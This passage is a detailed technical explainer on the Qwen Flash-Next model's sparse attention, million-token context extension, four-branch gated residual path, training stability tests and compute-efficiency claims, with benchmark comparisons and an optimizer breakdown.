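| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Every token | 2,048 single tokens | An entry for every token |
| DeepSeek-V4 (compressed layers) | Groups of four tokens | 512 or 1,024 merged entries, plus recent tokens | An entry for every four tokens, plus recent tokens |
| Flash-Next | Groups of four tokens | 512 groups, as 2,048 original tokens | An entry for every token |

Qwen's indexer is also lighter. It has four query heads, while DeepSeek-V4's has 64, according to *StreamIndex* (2026). That study found that every public implementation of the DeepSeek design it identified ran out of memory while computing index scores at 64,000 tokens or more on a single H200, an Nvidia GPU with about 140 gigabytes of memory. The failures came from how the programs stored the scores. *StreamIndex* offers a fix, but using a sixteenth as many heads makes the problem much smaller even without it. The Qwen team tested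 different numbers of heads and found that a few were enough to match full attention.

Another way to save work is to let several layers share one selection, as *IndexCache* proposes. The Qwen team tested a version of this in its 35-billion-parameter model. Sharing one selection between two layers halved the indexing time but scored below full attention on a long-text test. QSA matched full attention with a quarter of the original indexing time.

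This result may apply mainly to hybrids. Flash-Next has three GDN layers between each attention layer and the next, so successive attention layers are less likely to need the same tokens than neighbouring layers in an ordinary transformer.

The cost of the indexer remains an active problem. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which came out the month after Flash-Next, adds a hierarchical indexer.

### How much faster it is

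The Qwen team compared the speed of QSA and full attention at a length of one million tokens. QSA was 7.6 times as fast in prefill, when the model reads the prompt and processes many tokens at once, and 4.9 times as fast in decode, when it writes the answer token by token. The gains began at about 64,000 tokens and grew with length, so QSA makes little difference to the speed of an ordinary chat.

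These speedups are far smaller than the 80-fold reduction in multiplications because picking the best 512 of 250,000 scores takes time, and so does collecting tokens from scattered places in memory. Full attention reads its cache in order, which GPUs do efficiently.

The figures also cover only the attention module, including the indexer. The GDN layers, the experts and the rest of the model take as long as before. If attention took 80% of the total time, making it 7.6 times as fast would make the whole model 3.3 times as fast.

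In an independent study, *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention*, Kobayashi, Yamaguchi and Tokui (2026) applied a different kind of sparse attention to two Qwen3.5 models, which have the same three-to-one pattern of layers. At 512,000 to one million tokens, prefill became 3.9 to 4.3 times as fast in the attention layers, but only 2.3 to 3.0 times as fast in the whole models.

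Two other figures for Flash-Next are easy to confuse with these:

- LMSYS's guide attributes to Qwen speedups of 10.2 times in prefill and 6.6 times in decode, also for the attention module at a million tokens. The guide does not explain the difference from the technical report. The lower figures are the better guide, because the team published the test conditions with them.
- Nvidia cites an Alibaba test in which Flash-Next processed prompts of a million tokens at 8.6 times the rate of Qwen3.7-Plus. This does measure whole models, but it compares two different ones, and Flash-Next has only about a third as many active parameters. The server also already had 90% of the prompt tokens in its cache. That is realistic for a coding agent, which sends the same growing conversation again and again, but not for someone who submits a new document.

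QSA also speeds up multi-token prediction. The drafting module selects blocks once and reuses them for the whole draft, because the parts of a long text that matter hardly change over a few tokens. In a test on five sets of tasks, the model accepted an average of 4.07 tokens per round with QSA and 4.06 with full attention, so the shortcut did not make the drafts worse.

### Extending the window to a million tokens

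The native context window is 262,144 tokens, the same length as the sequences used in the last part of pre-training. Beyond that length, RoPE produces rotation angles that did not occur in training, so the model card recommends YaRN for longer texts.

RoPE rotates different parts of each query and key at different speeds. The fast rotations distinguish neighbouring tokens, and the slow ones indicate roughly how far apart distant tokens are. YaRN slows the slow rotations further and leaves the fast ones mostly unchanged. With a factor of four, the slow rotations turn as far over 400,000 tokens as they previously did over 100,000, which is within the native window. Four times the native window is 1,048,576 tokens, and the model card gives the limit as a million. Only the QSA layers use RoPE, so the GDN layers need no adjustment.

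The common programs for running the model apply the same YaRN factor to every text, so distances in short texts also look smaller than they did in training. The model card warns that this may reduce quality on short texts, but does not state by how much. It advises users to turn YaRN on only when they need it, and to choose a factor of two if their texts usually have about 524,000 tokens. The hosted Qwen3.8-Flash offers a million tokens by default.

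For demanding agent tasks, the model card recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning and another 131,072 for the final answer. Both count towards the context window and together exceed its native size, so a user who follows this advice needs YaRN even for a short prompt.

### How well it finds information in long texts

The Qwen team tested retrieval with RULER and MRCR. RULER is a set of artificial tasks, such as finding a value hidden under a certain name or listing the most common words. MRCR uses a long conversation in which the user makes several nearly identical requests, such as asking eight times for a poem on the same subject. The model must then reproduce one of the answers, such as the third poem, and its score depends on how closely its text matches the original.

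| Test and length in tokens | Full attention | QSA |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, up to 128,000 | 99.84 | 99.89 |
| RULER, 128,000–256,000 | 99.81 | 99.62 |
| RULER, 256,000–512,000 | 97.65 | 98.95 |
| RULER, 512,000–1 million | 90.08 | 93.00 |
| MRCR with eight similar passages, 128,000 | 97.14 | 95.98 |
| MRCR, 256,000 | 94.20 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 512,000 | 30.66 | 40.53 |
| MRCR, 1 million | 20.71 | 26.44 |

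Both versions do very well within the native window, where QSA loses at most about one point. Beyond it, the RULER score falls only to 93, but the MRCR score drops from 93.0 at 256,000 tokens to 40.5 at 512,000 and 26.4 at a million.

The version with full attention falls even further, so sparse attention is not the cause of the drop. QSA may do better at these lengths because it reads only about 2,048 tokens, so fewer irrelevant ones draw attention away from the right passage.

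The high RULER scores partly reflect easy tasks. Kobayashi and colleagues found that most of RULER's thirteen tasks were too easy to distinguish between methods even at 512,000 tokens, so they used five of the harder ones. On those, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with full attention scored 84.4 at 512,000 tokens and 73.2 at a million. An average of 93 across all thirteen tasks could therefore include much weaker results on some of them.

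The sharp drop on MRCR is harder to explain. It comes where the native window ends, which suggests that the extension is at least partly responsible. But Kobayashi and colleagues also ran the eight-passage test on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, another model extended with YaRN, and its score fell only from 0.655 at 256,000 tokens to 0.564 at 512,000, on a scale from 0 to 1. That model scored much lower than Flash-Next within the native window and higher beyond it.

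The two tests differed in ways that could affect the scores. Kobayashi and colleagues let the model reason before answering, and they left out one part of YaRN because that gave the best results. The Qwen team did not report these settings for its longer texts, and it probably ran the test before post-training. The finished model may therefore score higher than 40.5 and 26.4 if it reasons first, but the model card has no long-text scores to confirm this.

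Krause tested the finished model with its experts compressed to about three bits per parameter. He mixed short stories into unrelated book text to make four documents of about 990,000 tokens each, then asked 64 questions about the stories. Each question came at least 500,000 tokens after the relevant facts. The model answered 51 correctly, or 80%. Four documents give only a rough estimate, but the result shows that the model can find and use facts from far outside its native window.

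Krause also measured how much the distant text affects the model's predictions. On eight passages that followed documents of this length, he compared the compressed model's predictions with those of the original model, which had the full text. The average difference was 0.065 when the compressed model also had the full text, and 0.593 when it had only about the last 16,000 tokens.

The stories in Krause's test stood out from the surrounding text, while the passages in MRCR closely resemble one another. For texts longer than 262,144 tokens, Flash-Next is therefore a better choice for finding a clause that appears once in a set of contracts than for picking out the third of eight similar drafts.

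## What does the four-branch residual path do?

The residual path carries each token's information from one layer to the next. Most models carry it as a single list of numbers. Flash-Next keeps four lists, called branches, and a learned gate controls how much each layer reads from each branch. The Qwen team calls this design Gated Residual (GR). In the team's tests, GR raised the average benchmark score by almost four points over the ordinary design, about as much as the best rival design did. The gate also made training much less prone to sudden jumps in error.

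### The weakness of a single path

Each of Flash-Next's 48 layers has two sublayers: GDN or QSA, followed by the experts. In an ordinary transformer, a sublayer reads the token's list of numbers, computes an update and adds it to the list:

x_new = x + F(Norm(x))

Here x is the list, F is the sublayer, and Norm rescales the list to a standard size before it enters the sublayer. Plain addition carries the old list forward, so every sublayer has a direct path to the model's output, which makes deep networks much easier to train.

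The drawback is that all the updates share one list. Suppose each sublayer adds an update of the same size, unrelated to the others. The list then grows with the square root of the number of updates, so it is five times as large as any one update after 25, and about ten times as large after 96, the number of sublayers in Flash-Next. Norm shrinks the list back to the standard size, so the first update reaches later sublayers at a fifth of its strength, then at about a tenth. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that each new update is also smaller relative to everything already in the list, which weakens late updates too.

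*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that this limits ordinary models. It trained models of about 400 million parameters, making them narrower as it added layers. Going from 16 to 32 layers raised the loss from 2.759 to 2.782 with the ordinary path. With Hyper-Connections, an earlier design with several parallel branches, the loss fell from 2.729 to 2.699. However, *DepthBench* did not test GR, and a more constrained version of Hyper-Connections showed no consistent gain from extra layers.

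### From one branch to four

The simplest way to widen the path is to keep four copies of the token's list, called branches. Each sublayer reads a weighted sum of the four, with weights that are fixed after training, and adds its output to one branch, taking the branches in turn. This method needs almost no extra arithmetic. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the method lowered the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model by about 0.01.

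Hyper-Connections go further by making the weights depend on the current token, having each sublayer write to all the branches, and using a small matrix to mix the branches at every sublayer. The mixing is risky because its effects multiply. If each step enlarged the signal by 5%, 96 steps would enlarge it more than a hundredfold. In the DeepSeek paper *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) attributed severe training instability to the way Hyper-Connections disturb the direct path. Their version, mHC, keeps the mixing but makes every row and column of the matrix sum to approximately one, which prevents this kind of growth.

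GR has no mixing at all. Each branch carries its contents forward unchanged, apart from what the sublayers add. Most of the extra machinery is in the read. At each sublayer, the model works as follows:

1. It normalises each branch separately: R̂ᵢ = RMSNorm(Rᵢ).
2. It computes the read gates: G = σ(W_u · SiLU(¼ · W_d · R̂)).
3. It averages the gated branches to form the sublayer's input: x = ¼ (G₁⊙R̂₁ + G₂⊙R̂₂ + G₃⊙R̂₃ + G₄⊙R̂₄).
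4. The sublayer computes its output: y = F(x).
5. The model computes four write gates: s = 2σ(¼ · W_w · R̂).
6. It adds the output to every branch: Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ + sᵢy.

Rᵢ is branch i, a list of 2,560 numbers, and each position is called a channel. RMSNorm divides the list by its typical magnitude and multiplies each channel by a learned factor. R̂ without a subscript is all four normalised branches placed end to end, or 10,240 numbers. The matrix W_d compresses these to 320, the smooth function SiLU is applied to each, and W_u expands the result back to 10,240. The function σ then maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, which gives every channel of every branch its own read gate. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. W_w produces four numbers, one per branch, each between 0 and 2.

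Suppose a single channel has normalised values of 2, −1, 0.5 and 1 in the four branches, with read gates of 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The sublayer receives (1.8 − 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.2) / 4, or about 0.54, for that channel. Other channels can have different read gates. If the sublayer then outputs 0.4 for this channel and the write gates are 1.5, 0.1, 1 and 0.2, the four branches gain 0.6, 0.04, 0.4 and 0.08. The same four write gates apply to all 2,560 channels.

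Sebastian Raschka's *Gated Residuals* explains that after the final layer, one last read merges the four branches into a single list for the model's output.

The narrow step through 320 numbers keeps the gates' parameter count low. A single matrix from 10,240 numbers to 10,240 would have 105 million parameters per sublayer, whereas the two narrow matrices have 6.6 million in total.

### Does it beat simpler designs?

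The Qwen team trained models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 560 billion tokens each. The three wider designs all had four branches. "Static" means that the weights for reading and writing are fixed after training, and "dynamic" means that the model computes them for each token.

| Residual path | Loss | Average of nine tests | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | MATH (mathematics) | EvalPlus (short Python programs) |
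|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.617 | 50.91 | 38.40 | 53.92 | 49.25 |
| mHC, static | 1.596 | 52.49 | 43.69 | 55.08 | 49.59 |
| mHC, dynamic | 1.594 | 54.47 | 45.84 | 59.54 | 52.16 |
| GR | 1.590 | 54.66 | 46.02 | 61.18 | 51.36 |

GR beat the ordinary path on all nine tests, by 3.75 points on average. Against dynamic mHC, it was ahead on five tests and behind on four, and almost all of its small average lead comes from MATH. Since the team gives only one result per design, it is fair to conclude, as the team does, that GR and dynamic mHC perform about equally.

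Switching from static to dynamic weights shows why the team did not rely on loss alone. It lowered the loss by only 0.002 but raised the average score by 1.98 points. Widening the path with static weights had lowered the loss ten times as much but raised the average by only 1.58 points.

The team settled the details of GR through other experiments in the series. Giving each channel its own read gate helped, but doing the same for write gates made almost no difference, so the team kept one write-gate value per branch. Computing the gates from all four branches worked better than using only the last branch or a pooled summary. Mixing the branches brought no significant improvement once the reads and writes were flexible enough.

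*On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on mixing with its own models. At 30 billion parameters, mHC averaged 62.9 on fourteen tests and a version without mixing averaged 62.8, compared with 59.3 for the ordinary path. In a smaller model, mixing with an unconstrained matrix did help, raising the average from 55.4 to 56.2. The constraint that makes mHC safe therefore seems to remove most of the benefit of mixing. The version without mixing had one read gate per branch, so these results support GR's omission of mixing but not its channel-by-channel read.

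#### How much data GR saves

The Qwen team's main efficiency argument for GR is that it moves less data. Mixing requires the model to reread all four branches at every sublayer, and when a model generates one token at a time, moving data takes longer than arithmetic. How much less data GR moves depends on the software. Zhang and colleagues counted how many numbers the residual path moves per token and sublayer, in multiples of an ordinary list's length. A simple implementation of mHC moves 34 lists, but one that combines the mixing with the write moves 18, the same as their version without mixing.

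GR also needs much larger gates than mHC, although it is simpler because it needs no constraint on a mixing matrix. With Flash-Next's dimensions, mHC's gates and mixing matrices would take about 24 million parameters across all 96 sublayers, compared with 0.6 billion for GR.

#### What GR still cannot do

*GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bottleneck that remains in this family of designs. Each sublayer reads one blended list and writes scaled copies of one output, however many branches there are. Splitting each sublayer into eight groups, each with its own read and write, lowered the loss of a 430-million-parameter model from 2.035 to 2.016. The baseline was a four-branch design without GR's channel gates, so the same change might improve GR less.

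Li and colleagues also note that GR's gates are always positive, so they can weaken a branch but cannot subtract one branch from another. In their tests, gates that could go negative brought a small gain. The Qwen team had found positive gates better than the type that Hyper-Connections use, which can also go negative. The two results are compatible, because Li and colleagues used a different gate function and had to fix the read in the first layer to keep training stable.

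### Comparison with Attention Residuals

Attention Residuals, a design from the team behind the Kimi models, abandons the running sum. The model stores the output of every earlier sublayer separately, and each new sublayer takes a weighted average of them:

input = α₀o₀ + α₁o₁ + … + αₙoₙ

Here o₀ is the token embedding, o₁ to oₙ are the earlier outputs, and the weights α add up to one. The model computes the weights much as in ordinary attention, by comparing each stored output with a query that the current sublayer learned in training. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari et al., 2026) describes the difference as one of storage, since this memory grows with every sublayer while designs with a set number of branches keep a fixed size. A block version reduces storage by adding up the outputs of several neighbouring sublayers and keeping only the sums.

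The Qwen team compared the designs in a 28-layer model, which has 56 sublayers. The team also tried each of the other designs with a gate like GR's after the normalisation.

| Residual path | Loss without the gate | Loss with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.789 | 1.787 |
| Attention Residuals, blocks of four sublayers | 1.773 | 1.768 |
| Attention Residuals, blocks of two | 1.770 | 1.766 |
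| Attention Residuals, every output stored | 1.762 | 1.758 |
| GR | – | 1.762 |

The team describes GR as level with the full version of Attention Residuals, but only GR has a gate in that comparison. When both have a gate, Attention Residuals is ahead by 0.004, though the team gives no benchmark scores for this comparison.

The full version needs more memory traffic than GR. In a model with 96 sublayers, the last sublayer would read 96 stored lists, while GR always reads four. The total for the whole model would be 4,656 lists per token, compared with 384 for GR's reads. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) also identifies memory and communication as the main obstacles to using the full version. GR did beat the block version, which needs less memory traffic than the full one, including in a 48-layer model, where GR's loss was 1.707, compared with 1.711.

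In the top row, adding a gate to the ordinary path lowered the loss by only 0.002, whereas GR lowered it by 0.027. Most of GR's improvement in loss therefore depends on having more than one branch.

### What the branches carry

GR never mixes its branches, so each branch is the token embedding plus a scaled copy of every earlier sublayer's output. Researchers can therefore calculate exactly how much of a sublayer's input came from each earlier sublayer. The Qwen team did this for a 20-layer model with GR and an otherwise identical one without it. They measured each contribution's share of a sublayer's input by its size, with the shares for each sublayer adding up to one.

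One branch specialised in carrying information across many layers. The model wrote to it most heavily in the first layer and hardly changed it afterwards, so later layers could still read the early information. The other three mostly connected nearby layers. In all five GR checkpoints the team examined, one branch had a typical span of 10.9 layers, while the other three had spans of 3.4 to 3.9. Different branches took the long-range role in different checkpoints, since all four start out interchangeable.

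The clearest long-range connection ran from the GDN sublayer in layer 0, the first layer, to the attention sublayer in layer 15. The GDN output's share of the attention input rose from 2.0% without GR to 13.8% with it. Thirty sublayers had written to the path before layer 15, so an equal split would give each about 3%. GR also strengthened some short connections. For example, the share of layer 11's attention input that came from layer 10's GDN output rose by 11.7 percentage points.

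The expert sublayer in layer 0 used two branches at once. Its share of the input at layer 15 rose from 0.8% to 5.8% on the long-range branch, and its share at layer 2 rose from 13.9% to 19.2% on a local branch. A single path cannot adjust the two shares separately because everything in it fades at the same rate.

The average distance between writer and reader was almost the same with GR (3.97 layers) as without it (3.91). GR mainly shifted connections away from spans of 2 to 12 layers and toward adjacent layers and spans of more than 12.

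Most of the sublayers that read heavily from these connections were attention sublayers. The team suggests that attention combines early information that the GDN layers have lost in compression. That is plausible, but the analysis measures only the size of each contribution, and the team did not report removing the long-range branch to see which abilities got worse.

### Why the gate makes training more stable

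Large training runs sometimes have loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error. A bad spike can force a team to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. GR's read gate came from earlier work on one likely cause of these spikes, a few channels with extremely large values.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that models use these outliers to control the scale of the other channels. For example, normalisation leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 9) into about (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 2), so the large value shrinks the other three to about a fifth of their size. The model can then multiply the large channel by a very small learned factor, so that the channel has little effect beyond setting the scale.

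Their experiments support this explanation. When they capped the values in the residual path of a 2-billion-parameter model at 100, training broke down. When they instead added a gate that could rescale channels directly, the largest value fell from about 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved slightly. GR's read step includes the same kind of gate.

#### The stress tests

The Qwen team raised the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters, to provoke in a moderate-sized model the kind of instability that usually appears only in very large runs. It trained 28-layer models with 25 billion parameters at two and four times the best learning rate, without gradually lowering it as usual. The team counted a step as a spike if its loss exceeded the median of the surrounding steps by more than 0.1.

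At twice the best learning rate, the Qwen3.5 design had 4.3 spikes per 10,000 steps with its original optimizer, AdamW, and 0.2 with the newer Muon optimizer, with or without GR. At four times the best rate, the AdamW run had 183 spikes per 10,000 steps, and the run with Muon and GR had none. The Muon run without GR also stayed within the team's limit on the size of each step's gradient, which the optimizer uses to update the parameters. These tests show a large benefit from the whole new recipe, but much of it comes from Muon.

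The team also tested the gate separately, training with and without it at three times the best learning rate while keeping AdamW, the model's structure and the order of the data the same. The gate reduced spikes from 32.0 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps, and reduced the number of steps that exceeded the gradient limit from 256 to 20. This is strong evidence that the gate makes training more stable, but not that the four branches do, because the test did not vary them.

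Outside evidence also suggests that leaving out the mixing helps. Zhang and colleagues trained 230-billion-parameter models at ten times their normal learning rate. The size of the gradient reached about 1.9 million with mHC, while the version without mixing remained stable.

#### The first 276 billion tokens

The team also compared three runs at the learning rate it used for Flash-Next. All three used Muon and the same data in the same order. The table gives the results after 276 billion tokens. For the gradient, it lists the typical size and the size exceeded in only one step in a thousand.

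| Run | Change in loss | Typical gradient size | One-in-a-thousand level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 design | – | 0.097 | 0.298 |
| Qwen3.5 design with GR | −0.026 | 0.053 | 0.071 |
| Full Flash-Next design | −0.058 | 0.043 | 0.066 |

GR alone accounts for 0.026 of the total 0.058 reduction in loss, almost the same as its effect in the smaller models. The n-gram table and further refinements to GR together account for the other 0.032. In the team's smaller experiments, a table of similar relative size lowered the loss by more than 0.032 on its own, so the table could account for most of that part of the reduction.

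GR roughly halved typical gradients and cut the rare large ones by about three-quarters. Only the run without GR exceeded the gradient limit. The comparison covers only the early part of training, but the team reports that Flash-Next completed its full run without a loss spike.

### A shortcut that failed after post-training

With four branches, the model must read and write 10,240 numbers instead of 2,560 at each of its 96 sublayers. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of training Flash-Next further as an agent, found that moving this data, rather than the arithmetic, limits the speed of these steps.

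Two of the four branches usually dominated at each sublayer, so the Qwen team tried letting each sublayer read only the two branches with the highest gates, both in models trained that way from the start and in models that switched partway through. Pre-training loss and benchmark scores hardly changed, but the models were clearly worse after post-training, and varying the restriction from layer to layer did not solve the problem. The team dropped the idea and has not published the scores, so how much quality fell is unknown.

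The attempt to do without positional encoding had failed in the same way. That is reason for some caution about GR's own ablations, which mostly compare base models. The released model was post-trained with all four branches, but there is no version with an ordinary residual path to compare it with.

The team also reduced memory traffic by storing the branches in 8 bits per number instead of 16, which halves the data with almost no loss of quality. Eight bits are accurate enough because the gates in GR and in the attention and GDN layers keep the values within a narrow range.

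## Did training really take one-ninth of the compute?

Pre-training Flash-Next probably did take about one-ninth of the arithmetic that Qwen3.7-Plus took. Flash-Next has about a third of the active parameters, and the Qwen team reports that it learned from about a third as many tokens. But the team has published neither token count, so nobody outside Alibaba can check the one-ninth figure. A ninth of the arithmetic also doesn't mean a ninth of the cost. The two base models score about the same on the team's tests.

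### The arithmetic

The usual estimate of training compute is:

FLOPs ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. The forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, takes about two, and the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about four.

In a comparison of two models the 6 cancels out, which leaves:

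(6 billion ÷ 17 billion) × ⅓ ≈ 0.118, or about 1/8.5

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* rounds this to "roughly 1/9". The ratio would be exactly one-ninth if Flash-Next had used 31.5% of its predecessor's tokens, which most people would also round to a third.

The rule is only approximate. Counting the output head would raise the 6 billion to about 6.7 billion, and the ratio would become 1/7.6 if the 17 billion for Qwen3.7-Plus already includes an output head. The rule also leaves out the work of comparing tokens in attention. With Flash-Next's dimensions, full attention adds about 5% to the total for 4,096-token texts, but for 262,144-token texts it takes three times as much arithmetic as the parameters do. The team used full attention for most of pre-training and has not disclosed how long the texts were. Training Qwen3.7-Plus also involved computing attention, so the effect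 on the ratio is probably modest.

Neither the technical report nor the model card that Unsloth reproduces gives a token count, GPU hours or a training cost. Outsiders can count Flash-Next's active parameters from the published weights, but they can't verify the team's "third of the tokens" figure.

Alibaba disclosed more about Qwen3-Next in 2025. Alibaba Cloud said the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, drawn from the 36 trillion in Qwen3's training data, and compared the model's GPU hours with those of two earlier models.

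### How compute became cost

The technical report's abstract refers to "training FLOPs". In the section on stability, however, the team itself writes of "a ninth of the training cost". Alibaba's launch statement, as 紫牛新闻 printed it, went further. It claimed that training took a ninth of the "resources", and put the fall in training cost at "nearly 90%" in the opening paragraph and at a flat 90% later on. (A cut to one-ninth is a fall of 88.9%.)

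News outlets mostly repeated the cost version. 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Flash，开源下一代Qwen4模型架构雏形* (2026) attributed the "nearly 90%" figure to Alibaba. But 量子位's *实测比DeepSeek便宜的Qwen 3.8 Flash，卷飞了* stated the one-ninth training cost as fact, and Pandaily put it in a headline.

Alibaba's own figures for Qwen3-Next show that compute and cost can differ widely. The table compares the model's FLOPs, estimated using the rule above, with the GPU hours Alibaba Cloud reported. It assumes both older models used all 36 trillion tokens.

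| Qwen3-Next compared with | Estimated FLOPs | Reported GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, a dense model | 3.9% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts | 42% | Under 80% |

GPU hours fell much less than FLOPs. Qwen3-Next needed 2.4 times as many hours as its FLOPs would suggest when compared with the dense model, and up to 1.9 times as many when compared with the other mixture-of-experts model. This is probably because GPUs spend more of their time moving data and less calculating when they work on many small experts and new kinds of layers.

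If Flash-Next's compute advantage over Qwen3.7-Plus shrank as much when measured in GPU hours, its training took between a fifth and a quarter as many GPU hours. This is only a guess. Both models are sparse, which should make the advantage shrink less, and the team has written code that runs the GDN layers at least twice as fast in training. But the four-branch residual path adds memory traffic that the FLOP count doesn't include. The cost of training also depends on what Alibaba pays for chips and electricity.

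### What the figure leaves out

**Post-training.** The team gives the one-ninth figure alongside the base models' scores and publishes nothing about the compute used for post-training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, can be a large part of that stage. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The coding and agent scores that Alibaba advertised therefore depend partly on compute that the one-ninth figure doesn't appear to include. If post-training each model took 10% of the compute used to pre-train the predecessor, Flash-Next's total would be about a fifth of the predecessor's.

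**Trial runs.** The team trained many smaller models to choose the design and settings. Two sets of experiments on batch size and learning rate, described below, had five runs each. The ten runs together took about 2 × 10²³ FLOPs by the same rule, enough to train a model with 6 billion active parameters on 5.4 trillion tokens. Counting all of this toward Flash-Next would be unfair, since the results also serve Qwen4, and Qwen3.7-Plus must have had trial runs too. But a company repeating the work from scratch would need similar experiments.

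Developers often use existing models to filter, rewrite or generate training text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) excludes distilled models, which learn from the output of other models, from its estimate of efficiency gains because distillation and large amounts of synthetic data add computation that is not counted in the final training run. The Qwen team does not disclose whether Flash-Next learned from text that larger Qwen models wrote. If it did, some of the saving in tokens came from computation that Alibaba had already done elsewhere.

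### Did quality hold?

Training with a ninth of the compute would be of little value if the model were much worse. The team tested both base models on fourteen benchmarks, which the table lists from Flash-Next's largest lead to its largest deficit.

| Test | Flash-Next | Qwen3.7-Plus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 89.33 | 85.42 | +3.91 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 51.36 | 48.42 | +2.94 |
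| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 73.23 | 70.90 | +2.33 |
| SWEBench-Pretrain (repairs to existing software) | 50.99 | 49.24 | +1.75 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 90.87 | 89.41 | +1.46 |
| EvalPlus (short Python programs) | 78.76 | 78.06 | +0.70 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.29 | 92.95 | +0.34 |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in several languages) | 84.86 | 84.53 | +0.33 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.36 | 90.43 | −0.07 |
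| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 51.42 | 51.52 | −0.10 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge in many languages) | 78.40 | 78.90 | −0.50 |
| MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU) | 90.68 | 91.47 | −0.79 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 72.78 | 74.38 | −1.60 |
| MultiPL-E (programs in several languages) | 79.09 | 81.68 | −2.59 |

Flash-Next leads on eight tests and trails on six, by 2.6 points at most. The plain averages are 76.8 and 76.2.

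That result is a tie. In one of the team's experiments, four models with almost identical loss scored from 77.5 to 80.9 on GSM8K, so scores can differ by a few points without a real difference in quality. Alibaba's launch statement named only three of the fourteen tests (SuperGPQA, GSM8K and SWEBench-Pretrain), and Flash-Next leads on all three.

The results on programming are mixed. Flash-Next falls furthest behind on MultiPL-E, which covers eight programming languages. It leads on SWEBench-Pretrain, but this is weak evidence that it repairs software better, because the test doesn't run the code. The team gave each model a description of a problem and the relevant files, then measured how closely the text of its proposed change matched the correct one, so a broken repair can score higher than a working one.

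The table also includes no tests of images or long texts. It supports the claim that Flash-Next matches its predecessor on short text tasks before post-training, so the claim of equal quality at one-ninth of the compute applies only to those tasks at that stage.

The team also compared Flash-Next with the base version of the dense model Qwen3.8-27B. Flash-Next scored higher on all fourteen tests, by 4.7 points on average and by 12 on MATH, while using less than a quarter as many parameters per token. But without Qwen3.8-27B's training token count, this comparison provides little evidence about training compute.

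#### New data as another explanation

Qwen3.7-Plus and Flash-Next belong to different generations, and the team doesn't claim they were trained on the same data. Developers keep improving their training data by removing duplicates and low-quality pages and adding mathematics, code and worked solutions. Better data could let a model reach the same scores with fewer tokens, even without a change in architecture. Newer data may also contain more material that resembles the tests.

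The best evidence that the design itself helped is the team's three runs on identical data, in which the full Flash-Next design had a loss 0.058 lower than the Qwen3.5 design after 276 billion tokens. The team did not convert this difference into a saving in tokens, or train the older design until it matched Flash-Next, which would have measured the saving directly. The one-ninth figure compares two finished models that differ in architecture, optimizer, settings and probably data, and no published experiment measures how much each difference contributed.

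### How could a third of the tokens be enough?

Besides the architecture, the team changed how training adjusts the parameters. At each training step, the program processes a batch of tokens and computes a gradient, which indicates how to change each parameter to lower the loss. The optimizer turns the gradient into an update.

#### The Muon optimizer

AdamW, the optimizer in the Qwen3.5 recipe, scales each parameter's update separately, based on the size of that parameter's recent gradients. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, updates each matrix of parameters as a whole.

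Suppose, for example, that recent gradients average to a matrix with rows (3, 2) and (2, 3). Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (5, 5), while multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the gradient is five times as strong in the first direction as in the second.

- If the gradients stay steady, AdamW scales all four entries to about the same size, which gives the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). This update turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), so the weaker direction has dropped out altogether.
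- Muon makes the update equally strong in every direction, which gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The weaker direction now changes as much as the stronger one.

This step is called orthogonalization. It plausibly helps the model learn more from each batch by picking up less common patterns in the text as well as the dominant ones.

Exact orthogonalization would be slow for large matrices, so the team approximates it with eight rounds of matrix multiplication. In stress tests, fewer rounds led to larger and more frequent jumps in the gradient. By the formula in the technical report, orthogonalizing all the experts' matrices takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per step, less than 1% of the work in a step with 8.4 million tokens. Giving Muon the whole matrices it needs was harder than handling the extra arithmetic, because the training software had divided them among many GPUs. The team wrote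 a new system to reassemble the matrices and spread the work evenly.

Muon trains more than 95% of the main model's parameters, because it trains the experts. The team kept AdamW where Muon did not help.

| Parameters | Optimizer | Finding or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, and the main matrices in the attention and GDN layers | Muon | These matrices transform one list of numbers into another, which suits orthogonalization |
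| Routers | AdamW | Muon made them unstable early in training and brought no significant gain later |
| The two narrow matrices in each residual gate | AdamW | It worked better, perhaps because these matrices are so long and thin |
| Output gates in the attention and GDN layers | AdamW | It did as well as Muon or slightly better |
| Decay and write strength in the GDN layers | AdamW | Each head has a single row of parameters here, so there are no directions to balance |
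| Token embedding and output head | AdamW | The team considers orthogonalization impractical or unhelpful here |
| N-gram table | Adam, a close relative of AdamW | The team turned off weight decay, which slowly shrinks parameters |

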